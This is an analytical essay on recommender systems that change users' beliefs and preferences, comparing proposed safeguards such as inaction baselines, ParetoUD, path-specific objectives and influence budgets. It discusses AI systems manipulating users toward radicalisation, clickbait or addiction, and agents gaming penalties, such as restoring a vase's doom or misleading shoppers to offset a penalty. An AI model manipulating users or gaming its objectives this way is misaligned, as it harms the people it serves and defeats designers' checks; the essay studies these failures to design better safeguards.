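A single video would make Bob a believer, so the constraint forbids the system from showing him any. In all five examples that Carroll and colleagues compare in detail, the constraint makes the system do nothing or stick to its default.

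The model allows the user state to include beliefs, and for a real recommender, much depends on whether it does. Suppose a shopper has never heard of a certain boot, and without the website she would have a 5% chance of hearing about it by tomorrow. If the site shows it to her, she is nearly certain to know about it. This difference breaks the constraint, even before she has formed any opinion of the boot. To comply, the site would have to leave her exactly as likely to know about the boot as if the site did not exist. The constraint applies whether or not the information is true and whether or not she wanted it. Showing her a useful item today breaks it even if she would have found the item by herself next week.

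Introducing people to things they do not know about is a large part of what recommenders are for, and on this definition all of it is influence. Strict limits would still allow a few services, such as a music app queuing the song a listener was about to put on anyway.

### A veto for every version of the user

ParetoUD, short for Pareto unambiguous desirability, is the milder of the two cautious objectives. It permits influence as long as every reachable version of the user likes the result at least as much as inaction. If *V(θ, policy)* is the total score that a person in state *θ* would expect to give a policy, the rule requires:

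*V(θ, policy) ≥ V(θ, inaction)* for every reachable *θ*

Inaction always passes this test because it is being compared with itself. To avoid choosing inaction needlessly, the rule then discards any policy if another permitted policy is better for at least one version of the user and worse for none.

Carroll and colleagues took the idea from game theory, where a fair deal is one that no participant would rather leave. The rule also resembles the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that a nudge is acceptable if the person agrees both before and after it that it was beneficial. The rule has the advantage that each version compares two policies only on its own scale, so the rule never compares one version's points with another's.

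The rule gives Bob no videos at all. If the system shows videos in a share *p* of the steps, original Bob's average score is 10 − 110*p*, which is below the 10 he gives inaction for any *p* above zero. The size of his objection makes no difference. If he scored videos at +9 instead of −100, the rule would still exclude them for falling one point short of inaction, however much the believer enjoyed them.

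The rule also blocks influence that many people would welcome. In an example from the paper's appendix, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores nudges at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are the same, so any rule based only on these scores must treat an exercise nudge and a conspiracy video alike. Carroll and colleagues rate leaving Diana on the couch as roughly acceptable, because she may have good reason not to want to be bothered. But no such rule can satisfy someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone.

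### When the rule permits a recommendation

The paper gives one clear case where the unanimity rule allows influence. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to take either path. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both of them, and Taylor now, prefer either career to staying stuck. The rule therefore permits persuading Taylor in either direction but does not permit doing nothing.

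Kanwal and Tran therefore slightly overstate their case when they write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD and that the rule "collapses alignment into triviality". Inaction always passes the unanimity test, but the rule excludes it if everyone prefers another option. Their worry that the rule would often recommend inaction in real settings does not depend on this point.

For a similar case with a recommender, suppose the boot shopper is planning a rocky hike, and a website can show her stiff-soled boots with a note on why soles matter. Before reading the note, she would score the recommendation at 3 and seeing nothing at 0. After reading it, she would score them at 8 and −2. She prefers the recommendation both before and after, so ParetoUD permits it. The strict constraint forbids it because she learns something from the note.

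Suppose the website also has a large collection of articles on barefoot running. Reading enough of them would turn her into an enthusiast who scores stiff boots at −4 and seeing nothing at 0. Because this version of her is reachable, she has a veto, and the recommendation fails even if the site never shows her any of those articles. A recommender with a bigger catalogue, or a better ability to change people, can reach more versions of each user, and each version has a veto. The boot recommendation would pass if only the versions that the policy would really produce had a say, as in Pettigrew's before-and-after test. That change would not help Diana, because her tired self objects beforehand.

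Unanimity can also permit influence that looks questionable. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, which gives him a score of −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI assistant can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. But the anxious Charlie scores his days at −5. ParetoUD does not count this loss, because anxiety lowers his scores for one and two units equally and so doesn't change which he prefers. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

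### How far small examples carry

Carroll and colleagues describe their examples as proofs that failures exist. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that an objective is safe in every setting, and they refute it convincingly for the six objectives that err towards influence.

The examples are much weaker evidence that a strict limit would make a real recommender useless. In all five main examples, the system has only one or two alternatives to its default, and every alternative changes the user, so a strict limit leaves only the default. A film service has thousands of possible actions, and some of them may help a viewer without changing her in any way that matters. The examples don't show how many of these there are. That depends on how much real shoppers, viewers and listeners change when a recommender helps them, and on how much detail the designer uses to describe them.

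The authors also assume that the system knows how every version of the user would score every action. They argue that this strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. They are right that it would still be difficult to choose whose scores count. But anyone applying ParetoUD would also have to estimate the scores of versions of the user who do not exist yet, and a cautious designer who was unsure of those scores would forbid even more actions.

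### Measuring from something other than inaction

One reply is to compare the user with someone on an ordinary feed instead of someone without the recommender. Social media researchers often use a feed that shows the newest posts first for this comparison. Carroll and colleagues do something similar in a clickbait example, treating ordinary news as the default, so the system that "does nothing" is still a working news feed.

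Inaction is also a poor baseline for many other AI systems. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss penalties on the changes that an AI system makes to its surroundings. They note that doing nothing is usually safe for a cleaning robot, but a car that does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Experts can sometimes design a safer baseline by hand, but this takes time and is not always feasible.

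However, changing the baseline does not loosen a strict constraint. If the user must develop exactly as she would on a newest-first feed, she cannot learn anything from the recommender that she would not have learned from that feed.

ParetoUD can become just as rigid. Suppose the baseline is a feed that shows Bob conspiracy videos half the time. Original Bob would veto any increase and the believer would veto any reduction, so the rule would permit only a share of one half. Anyone who chooses a baseline other than inaction accepts whatever influence it has, and has to defend that choice.

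Baselines can also create new problems when a designer turns the limit into a penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) describes an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. To avoid the penalty, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. A recommender with this kind of penalty might teach a shopper about soles, make the sale, and then show her misleading articles until she knew as little as before.

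The same paper also considers a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This removes the reason to put the vase back, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it can also remove the reason to undo real harm. In their example, an agent opens the door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The agent is penalized when it opens the door, and closing it afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. A recommender that had given someone a false impression would likewise gain nothing by correcting it.

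### Allowing some influence

The most direct reply is to allow small changes, as Kanwal and Tran do with their influence budget. A shopper could then learn that a boot exists, as long as the change in her stayed under the limit. But the system would no longer guarantee an absence of influence, and someone would have to decide how much is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran leave designers to choose the limit, the baseline and the measure of distance, and say that those choices reflect values as well as facts. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's preferences already involve something like addiction, because protecting her agency may then require changing her.

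A limit on the amount of change can still lead to the wrong change. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The penalty may favor a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen.

They also warn that a weighted penalty can be very hard to tune. Engineers often start with a high weight and reduce it until the system does what they want, but the system may jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. This happens in Bob's case if the system loses *λ* points for every step he spends as a believer. Showing him a video at every step makes him a believer for nine of the ten steps, so it earns 800 − 9*λ* points, compared with 100 for doing nothing. The best policy is therefore to show him a video at every step if the weight is below about 78, and none if it is above. No weight makes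 a compromise the single best policy.

### Describing the user more coarsely

A designer could keep the strict constraint but apply it only to the user's preferences. Carroll and colleagues lean towards this. Someone who refuses a second breakfast because he has just eaten has not changed his tastes in any interesting sense, and they think the same is generally true of someone who has only changed her beliefs about the world. Kanwal and Tran likewise treat beliefs and preferences as separate parts of the user. A recommender could then help a shopper learn about a boot without breaking the constraint, and could do a great deal of other useful work.

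The drawback is that deception no longer breaks the constraint either. A recommender could falsely tell the shopper that a bad boot is waterproof without changing her preferences. The designer therefore needs another rule for beliefs. Carroll and colleagues suggest scoring everything as the user would if her beliefs were correct, so someone has to decide what is correct.

Bob's becoming a conspiracy theorist is largely a change of belief. If the user state is defined too narrowly to include beliefs, that change might not count as influence at all, and the strict constraint would miss the example chosen to illustrate the danger.

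The separation is also difficult in practice. Carroll and colleagues note that current methods for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour mix those preferences with beliefs, moods and biases.

Another option is to describe users in broad categories. If a system records only whether someone is interested in hiking, it will not register small changes in what she knows about boots. Lindner and colleagues find that this solves only part of the problem. Small causes can grow into differences that show up even in a coarse description, and an advanced system may develop a finer description of its own, which the designer does not control. A coarse description also hides small harmful changes along with small useful ones.

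### Acceptable help without a best policy

Carroll and colleagues still do not recommend strict limits. They point out that beneficial influence may be the whole purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. They doubt that anyone can define the best policy for a person whose preferences change, but they think designers may find trade-offs that most people would accept, because people already do this with each other. Teachers and friends help people who are changing without a theory of which version of the person should have the final say. Carroll and colleagues compare this to voting, which societies use even though theorists have proved that no method of combining people's preferences has every property one would want.

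The comparison with human helpers, though encouraging, fits a recommender less well than a tutor. A friend advises one person, usually about one thing at a time, and can see when the advice is unwelcome. A social media company has to write one objective that covers everyone's hobbies, travel plans and politics, and Carroll and colleagues say it will often be prohibitively hard to design one that behaves acceptably in every case. Where no action is unambiguously good, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all. Under ParetoUD, that question would arise for almost any large platform, because for nearly anything it could show a user, some reachable version of that user would probably object.

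## The case that mild restraints leave harmful influence in place

A strict limit counts every change in the user, which leaves a recommender with little it can do. Farquhar and colleagues take a milder approach, removing the recommender's incentive to change people but leaving it free to do so. Their own experiment showed the problem with this approach, which is that people may keep changing anyway.

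### Taking away the credit for changing someone

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would trust a company to rank them from best to worst, and a system that tried to change them could do real damage. A market price can also be delicate, since deliberately moving it may be illegal.

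Their path-specific objective gives a recommender credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The scoring has four steps:

1. The designer divides the world into a delicate part, *z*, such as the user's tastes, and everything else, *s*.
2. The designer chooses a default way of acting, such as a random feed, and forecasts the course *z̄* that the delicate part would follow under it.
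3. For each possible action *a*, the system works out what would happen to everything else if it took that action while the delicate part stayed on its default course.
4. It adds up the reward along this imagined course and takes the action with the highest total.

If *U* is the total reward, an ordinary system maximises *U(s(a, z(a)), z(a))*, so an action can earn reward by changing *z*. The path-specific system maximises *U(s(a, z̄), z̄)*, where *z̄* is a forecast that must not depend on the action the system is scoring. Otherwise, the action could again earn reward through its effect on *z*. A designer who cannot simulate a default feed to produce the forecast can assume a simple rule for how tastes develop, or hold them fixed.

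An experiment on real people cannot measure this score beyond a single step, because a recommendation changes the person and everything else at the same time. Designers therefore need a simulation or extra assumptions. A rough forecast may make the score inaccurate, but it still removes the incentive to influence users, provided the forecast does not depend on the recommendation.

### The person on the path

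Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short route, which runs beside a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the world.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way round | Earns 1, and the run ends | Earns 1, and the run ends |
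| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Earns 10, and the run ends |
| Push the person | Earns 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as though the person were still on the path. On that assumption the short way earns nothing, so the agent has no reason to push and takes the long way, earning 1.

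A penalty of 11 for pushing would also have worked here, since the ordinary plan would then score −1. But someone would have to quantify the harm, which is much harder when the harm is a change in somebody's political views.

The agent does not try to keep the person on the path, either. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that takes a random action 10% of the time. If a random action knocks the person into the river, the agent then chooses the short way. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushing, which implies that it pushed the person in about one run in twenty.

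Farquhar and colleagues say that we often want this flexibility, and in a recommender we often do. If a man takes up cycling because of a friend, his video service should adapt its recommendations. But suppose the service's own recommendations had made him more partisan. A version that starts afresh from his current tastes at each step would treat his partisanship as given and choose videos to suit it. Those videos might make him slightly more partisan, and the next step would start from his changed tastes.

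### Drift that continued without an incentive

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on recommendations in a simulation from Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a chance of clicking on each article type, and a loyalty that determines how often its members visit. A click earns the recommender one point and raises the loyalty of the user who clicked. Users also become more interested in the article types the recommender shows them.

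The recommenders are small neural networks that learn from clicks. Every ten steps, the training procedure replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This can reward influence even though the networks learn from immediate clicks, because a network is more likely to survive if its users have become easy to please. A company does something similar when it runs several myopic recommenders for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks.

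Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score that decides which networks to copy. One version scored the networks as though interests had never changed, another as though users had seen a random feed, and another as though each user type's favourite article had become slightly more popular at each step. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

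All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the random-feed version slowed it slightly more. Accuracy barely fell, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and training took less than 15% longer. These are good results for a restraint. The drawbacks look much smaller than those of the penalised training described earlier, although the two simulations are too different for a direct comparison.

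But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, because users in this simulation always grow fonder of what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the same topics.

Accuracy and drift were closely linked when Krueger and colleagues tried moving recommenders between separate groups of users, which makes a recommender less likely to benefit from the changes it has caused. Users drifted less at first, but only because the recommenders were learning more slowly. The swapping later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift grew.

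The simulation assumes that exposure changes tastes, so it cannot be used to estimate how much real people drift. It does show that if exposure has this effect, removing the incentive is not enough to prevent drift. Farquhar and colleagues do not score the users' final tastes, because they do not claim to know which tastes would be desirable, so their results do not establish whether the remaining drift is harmful. Some of it may be harmless, as when someone becomes fonder of gardening articles after reading several.

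### When good recommendations are also the ones that change people

Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or even use it as a mallet.

They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people already encounter influences from many directions and can think for themselves. That seems plausible for someone who reads several newspapers, but less so for someone who gets most of his news from one feed, because a feed that matches his views influences him mostly in one direction.

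They also describe how stability could fail. The content that most interests a user, given his current worldview, might also radicalise him. Suppose, for example, that a user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist one. Each left-wing post he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next one by one percentage point, and centrist posts have no effect.

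Over thirty recommendations, the path-specific objective scores an all-left feed at 12 clicks and an all-centrist feed at 3, so the recommender shows him only left-wing posts. By the end, his chance of clicking on one has risen to 70%, and he has clicked about 16 times. The objective doesn't count the extra four clicks, but the all-left feed scores higher even without them, so he sees the same posts that an ordinary recommender would have shown him.

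The objective would do much better in the user-tampering simulation, where the posts that hardened users' views were ones they rarely clicked.

Removing the incentive to influence users works well against influence that requires bad recommendations along the way, but does little against influence that comes from recommendations users already want. Which kind is more common on real platforms is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues accept that nobody can settle it by proof, since no number of harmless examples can show that a system is stable, even though one counterexample can show that it is unstable.

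### Freezing a model of the user

The simplest way to remove the incentive is to reward the recommender for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) sets out this design in a causal diagram. The recommender's choice still affects the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the reward. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a special case of their own design, in which the user's tastes stay the same by default.

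Everitt and colleagues define an incentive in a way that leaves out side effects. By their definition, a recommender has no incentive to change a user's opinions if its reward does not depend on them, even if every optimal policy would change those opinions in the same direction. The diagram can therefore show that a recommender gains nothing by changing the user, but not that the user will stay the same.

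The model may also have learned the harmful influence, because in practice a company would usually train it on past clicks. Suppose the records show that left-wing users who saw a run of right-wing posts later clicked on nearly everything from the left. A model trained on those records could learn to predict high clicks for that whole sequence, even when it starts from the user's original opinions. The frozen model would then include the hardening effect, and the recommender could earn reward by using that effect.

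*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises this objection formally. Its method tests whether the recommender would behave differently if people reacted differently to what they saw. If the model is learned from past clicks, it would, because different reactions would change the model's predictions and therefore which policy earns the most. The paper concludes that the recommender may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no such incentive. It adds that Everitt and colleagues probably had another procedure in mind, closer to the one from Farquhar and colleagues. But the same diagram fits both procedures, so a designer who checks only the diagram could approve the wrong one.

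Carey and colleagues had already seen part of the problem in their earlier version of the design. They wrote that the click prediction must not include the effect of changed opinions, and suggested using either a model that treats each post independently or one trained on users who have each seen only one post. Both would exclude the hardening effect but also lose useful information. For example, a model that treats each post independently cannot learn that people enjoy the second part of a series more after seeing the first.

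Carey and colleagues also warn that a recommender with no incentive to change a user's opinions may still have an incentive to change a proxy correlated with them. If it is rewarded for longer visits, and angry people stay longer, it may learn to make people angry, which may also change their opinions.

### Two clusters of belief

Matthew Sparr's master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, simulates users whose political beliefs change with the posts they see. Each user's belief lies between −1 (far left) and 1 (far right), and the recommender chooses among seven categories of posts on the same scale. The change in belief is proportional to *d(1 − d²)*, where *d* is the gap between the post and the user's belief, so a post less than one unit away attracts the user and a more distant one repels them. Users who click more are easier to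 move, and users who get too many unwanted posts leave.

Sparr compared five recommenders on the same 1,000 users. One chose at random. Another followed a hand-written rule that sampled the categories for 25 recommendations and then always showed the category with the best click rate. The other three used reinforcement learning with different rewards.

| Recommender | Click rate | Users who left |
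|---|---:|---:|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for every click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on extreme posts | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded only for clicks on moderate posts | 51% | 23% |

Sparr calls the recommender in the third row the "no manipulation" agent. It still moved users towards two clusters of belief, at about −0.5 and 0.25. These are close to the two peaks in the starting population, so the recommender mostly sharpened an existing division. It showed hardly any extreme posts, and no far-right users remained at the end, although some may have left instead of changing their minds. Sparr notes that the average distance between users' beliefs grew while extreme views became rarer. It is hard to say whether that is better or worse than before.

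This result is weaker evidence against mild restraints than the agent's name suggests, because the agent was unrestrained. Sparr writes that it had no incentive to shift users' preferences, but its reward counted later clicks by users whose beliefs it had already changed, so it could have had an incentive to influence them, in the sense used here.

The hand-written rule is better evidence, because it did no long-run planning and gave no weight to how users might change, yet it still moved them into seven narrow ranges of belief. The likely reason, given the equation, is that once the rule settles on a category, every post it shows comes from the same band of the scale and pulls the user towards that band. Finding what someone likes and showing more of it, the simplest form of personalisation, was therefore enough to sort people into groups.

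Judging by Sparr's figures, a company that watched only clicks could also miss deliberate influence. The recommender in the fourth row drove users to around −0.8 or 0.8, far from where most of them began. Its click rate was only one percentage point below that of the recommender rewarded for every click.

### Why a shorter horizon is not a safe restraint

Another mild restraint is to train the recommender on a short horizon, so that it counts reward over only a few steps. This removes the incentive to change users for the sake of reward that comes later. Carroll and colleagues agree that it prevents some kinds of influence, since training that counts only three steps of reward can't reinforce a plan that takes ten steps to work. But they also give an example in which a system trained on a short horizon causes harm that one trained on a longer horizon avoids.

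In the example, a site can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait earns more at first, but it makes the reader lose trust in the site, which reduces later earnings from both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the site earns 2 points for showing a trusting reader news and 3 for clickbait, but only 1 for either once the reader loses trust, which never returns. A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait immediately and earns 3 + 9 = 12 points over ten steps, while showing only news would have earned 20. A system that plans over all ten steps earns 21 by showing news nine times and clickbait only at the end, when a loss of trust can no longer reduce later earnings.

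According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait, and its test succeeded.

Longer horizons bring back the other danger. The theorem from Carroll and colleagues implies that a one-way change in the user becomes optimal over a long enough horizon if it raises the best average reward. The reasoning is simple. Let *K* be the one-off cost of changing the user and *g* the average gain per step afterwards. Over *H* steps, influence earns about *gH − K* more than leaving the user alone, which is positive when

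*H > K / g*

The theorem does not strictly apply to Bob, because he can stop believing in conspiracy theories, but the arithmetic is the same. Showing him videos throughout earns 100*H* − 200 and leaving him alone earns 10*H*, so *K* is 200 and *g* is 90. Influencing him therefore earns more from the third step on.

The theorem does not imply that longer horizons always make influence more attractive, because the gains may fade. In an example from the paper's appendix, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing her loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points in the third and one point less in each step after that. With a horizon of one step, the system cannot change her. With two to five steps it can, but leaving her alone earns more in total. Influence is the best policy from six to fifteen steps, and from sixteen steps onwards leaving her alone is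 better again.

Even a designer who could list every kind of influence would have no guarantee that some planning horizon rules out all the harmful ones. The horizon would have to be long enough to account for the harm clickbait does, but short enough that slower manipulation doesn't increase the system's reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a case where no such horizon may exist, because lengthening it to remove clickbait lets the system learn how to make people addicted.

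Combining a long horizon with a path-specific objective can also leave harmful influence in place. If the designer marks the reader's trust as delicate, the objective scores every step as though the reader still trusted the site, so it ignores the losses from changing the reader as well as the gains. With the numbers above, ten pieces of clickbait score 30 and ten pieces of news score 20, so the system shows clickbait throughout, although it will earn only 12. Carroll and colleagues get the same result for their natural shifts objective.

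The obvious fix is to leave trust out of the delicate part, as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. The recommender then has an incentive to keep the reader's trust, but also to build it by whatever means work, and trust can make the reader easier to influence. In Sparr's simulation, the recommender rewarded for clicks on extreme posts first showed mildly partisan users mildly partisan posts. Once they were clicking regularly and had become easier to influence, it switched to extreme posts.

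### The defenders' reply

Someone who favours these restraints can answer that they were meant to stop a system from searching for ways to change people, not to stop people from changing at all. A recommender with an incentive to influence users will try many sequences of posts, however strange, and keep those that change people in profitable directions. Without that incentive, it changes people only as a by-product of recommendations that score well for other reasons, so it has no reason to look for a user's weak points.

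Farquhar and colleagues compare this with the difference between safety and security in computing. A program that makes people type a file's name before deleting it protects them against accidents, but not against someone who wants the file gone. A password protects against both. If a restraint removes the motive to attack, protection against accidents may be enough.

This is a good argument against the most worrying kind of manipulation, and the restraint reduced accuracy very little in the simulation. Even a partial reduction in drift would be worth that loss. But the loss may also have been small because little changed. If the restrained recommenders were about as accurate as the others, they were probably showing people many of the same articles.

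Carroll and colleagues are less willing to assume that side effects are mild. They say a system has an incentive to influence users whenever every optimal policy changes the user relative to inaction, whether or not the change helps the system earn its reward. By this definition, a system rewarded only for behaving as randomly as possible has such an incentive if random behaviour changes people. That stretches the ordinary meaning of "incentive", and Everitt and colleagues would call the same change a side effect. The broader definition is still useful to someone auditing a platform, because it covers feeds that reliably radicalise people, which is harmful even if nothing in their training rewards it.

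### How to find out

An experiment could measure how much the incentive matters. A platform would randomly assign volunteers to one of three feeds: one trained for long-run engagement, one trained with a path-specific objective, and one that picks items at random. Researchers would survey the volunteers' tastes and beliefs away from the platform for several months. If beliefs moved by 2 points with the random feed and 10 with the engagement feed, a shift of 4 with the path-specific feed would mean that the incentive accounted for most of the extra movement and the defenders were largely right. A shift of 9 would mean that the incentive accounted for very little of it. The researchers would also need to ask people whether they welcomed the changes, since the size of a shift does not show whether it did harm.

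A smaller study could test stability more directly. Researchers would show people randomly chosen posts, then measure how much each post appealed to their original tastes and how much it changed those tastes. If the most appealing posts also changed tastes the most, removing the incentive to influence users would leave much of the influence in place.

In the 2025 study *SimUSER*, simulated film viewers drifted even though the recommender had been given no incentive to change them. A small music study by Nonnemaker and colleagues, also from 2025, is evidence for the other side, because planned influence was much stronger than plain exposure, though the listeners had chosen the new genre themselves. Neither study compared recommenders with and without an incentive to change users.

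## The case for limiting the kind of influence instead of the amount

The restraints described so far depend on how far people move, or on what a recommender gains by moving them, but not on whether people wanted to move. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, consider this their main fault. Some users like the change that a recommendation causes in them, and tracing causes cannot show which users those are: "Causal analysis alone won't cut it." They find the reasoning behind the 2022 influence penalty promising but its execution poor, because in practice the penalty uses a random feed as the standard for natural change.

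If they are right, the dilemma comes from penalising all change, whether welcome or not. A single limit on the amount of change can allow help and block manipulation only when manipulation requires a larger change than help does. A designer who could first tell welcome changes from unwelcome ones could leave people free to make the welcome ones and strictly limit the rest, whatever their size.

### Preferences about preferences

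Ashton and Franklin would sort changes by people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't. Combining the two levels gives four cases:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

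A man who hates exercise and is unhappy about that belongs in the bottom right. A recommender that records only clicks can at best learn which column someone is in, because a viewer who enjoys celebrity gossip and one who enjoys it but wishes she didn't may produce the same clicks.

People don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, so Ashton and Franklin also consider what people want their future preferences to be. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because so much good cooking includes them. A recommender would do harm if it changed someone's tastes against such a wish, or if it kept the person from fulfilling it, "potentially trapping users in a unwanted preference state". A recipe service with a strong penalty for departing from users' initial tastes could keep that person from learning to like mushrooms.

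People also care how a change comes about. Ashton and Franklin think most people approve of changes that come from knowledge or experience they sought out, but object when someone else changes them without permission. The same new taste could therefore be acceptable or not, depending on how the person acquired it.

Diana and Bob gave identical scores in the 2024 examples from Carroll and colleagues, but meta-preferences can distinguish their cases. Diana may wish she enjoyed exercise, which would justify a nudge, while Bob has no wish to become a believer. If Diana is content to be someone who rests after work, the trainer should leave her alone too.

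The listener who came to love jazz would also do better. If she had told the service that she wanted broader tastes, it could drop the penalty for that change and compare the tracks by her current enjoyment, 0.9 for jazz and 0.6 for pop. That general wish would be enough, even if she hadn't thought of jazz herself.

### Asking before a change

A recommender could respect these wishes by asking for consent. Ashton and Franklin propose that if a system can predict how a recommendation would change someone, it should ask whether they are comfortable with that before showing the recommendation. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. The system could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it had inferred from a few evenings' viewing that a user likes 1970s musicals, the user could correct this, and the system would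 treat those evenings as an anomaly.

The proposal depends heavily on the prediction. Film classifiers describe what is in a film, which is much easier than forecasting how it will affect a particular viewer. In the 2022 simulations, the learned user model was least accurate about the unpenalised recommender, and it underestimated that recommender's effects. A consent notice based on such a model would understate the change when people most needed the warning. A more practical notice might describe the content, such as the fact that a series has sixty episodes and nearly all end on a cliffhanger, and leave the forecast to the viewer.

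### Four criteria for manipulation

Consent helps with changes that someone can foresee and describe, but a designer also needs a way to recognise manipulation that nobody planned. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger, 2023) reviews earlier definitions and identifies four recurring criteria: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Two of their examples show how the criteria work. A teaching system chooses the order of maths exercises to improve what a pupil learns. A video service steers a viewer into a long series, because people who have already spent hours on something tend to continue to avoid wasting those hours. The answers below assume that the pupil does learn and that the viewer would rather have spent the time on something else.

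| Criterion | Question | Maths exercise | Video series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person raise the system's reward in training? | Yes, if the reward is for learning | Yes, if the reward is for watch time |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it had planned the change? | Yes, if it adapts the order to bring the change about | Yes, if it adapts its choices to keep him watching |
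| Covertness | Is the person unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Mostly no, since she came to learn | Yes |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without it? | No | Yes |

The two recommendations differ only in covertness and harm. A rule against every incentive to influence people would therefore remove the exercise along with the series, and Carroll and colleagues note that a teaching system without such an incentive would be effectively useless. That is a good reason to consider the kind of influence, but covertness and harm are hard criteria to apply.

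Covertness is a matter of degree. Almost everyone knows that a video service recommends videos without knowing why it recommended a particular one. Asking people whether they noticed an attempt to change them doesn't establish whether the influence was covert, because they may misunderstand the system or simply agree with the question. Researchers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Ashton and Franklin think a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how it works. The 2023 paper, which Ashton co-wrote, says covertness is probably required. On that account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But the paper also quotes a definition of coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice. A man who knows that his feed exploits his boredom, resents this and keeps scrolling has plenty of other choices,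 so "coercion" seems the wrong word. Ashton and Franklin's view fits his case better because it allows that he can be manipulated and know it.

Deciding whether influence harmed someone requires a judgement about what would have been good for them. Registering people as organ donors unless they opt out relies on their inertia and greatly increases registrations. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it does harm by bypassing people's deliberation. Judging whether a feed harmed someone by moving their politics to the left or right would be far more contentious.

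The other two criteria, incentive and intent, are easier to state than to use as a definition. A system may have an incentive to manipulate people and not act on it, and a system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance. Requiring intent would exclude such accidents, but testing for it may take access to the system's predictions about the world, which are often hidden inside a neural network. The authors treat incentives mainly as something to fix during training, because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn.

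### Influence budgets with other conditions attached

Kanwal and Tran combine a limit on the amount of influence with conditions on its kind. Their system estimates the person's well-being over the whole course of use from their behaviour, feedback and language. It then maximises this estimate using only policies that meet the conditions.

The limit starts from the distance between two averages. Let *θₜ* be the user's preferences at step *t*, and let *d* be some measure of distance:

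*Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | policy], E[θₜ | baseline] )*

*E[ ]* is the average over random outcomes. A policy must satisfy two caps:

*Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B*

*Δ(t) ≤ δ* for every *t*

*B* is the influence budget for the whole period, and *δ* is the most the user may differ from the baseline at any one step.

The right baseline for measuring influence depends on the setting. Suppose a pupil's interest in maths would stay at 2 out of 10 without any teaching, would reach 6 with a human tutor and reaches 7 with a teaching program. The program shifts her interest by 5 points compared with no teaching, but by only 1 compared with the tutor. A strict cap on the first measure would stop the program from doing its job. People generally accept that a good tutor changes what pupils care about, so a tutor's influence is a reasonable standard for teaching software. The drawback is that a program much better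 than a tutor at interesting pupils in maths would reach the cap sooner than a mediocre one.

Oddly, the total budget counts a lasting change again at every step. A listener who becomes 2 units fonder of jazz and stays that way uses up a budget of 100 in 50 steps, while a viewer whom a feed pushes 10 units towards a conspiracy theory for only five steps uses half of it. Kanwal and Tran intend the per-step cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits distance from the baseline, so a recommender could use the whole allowance in a single step. To limit speed, the cap would have to apply to how much the distance grows at each step.

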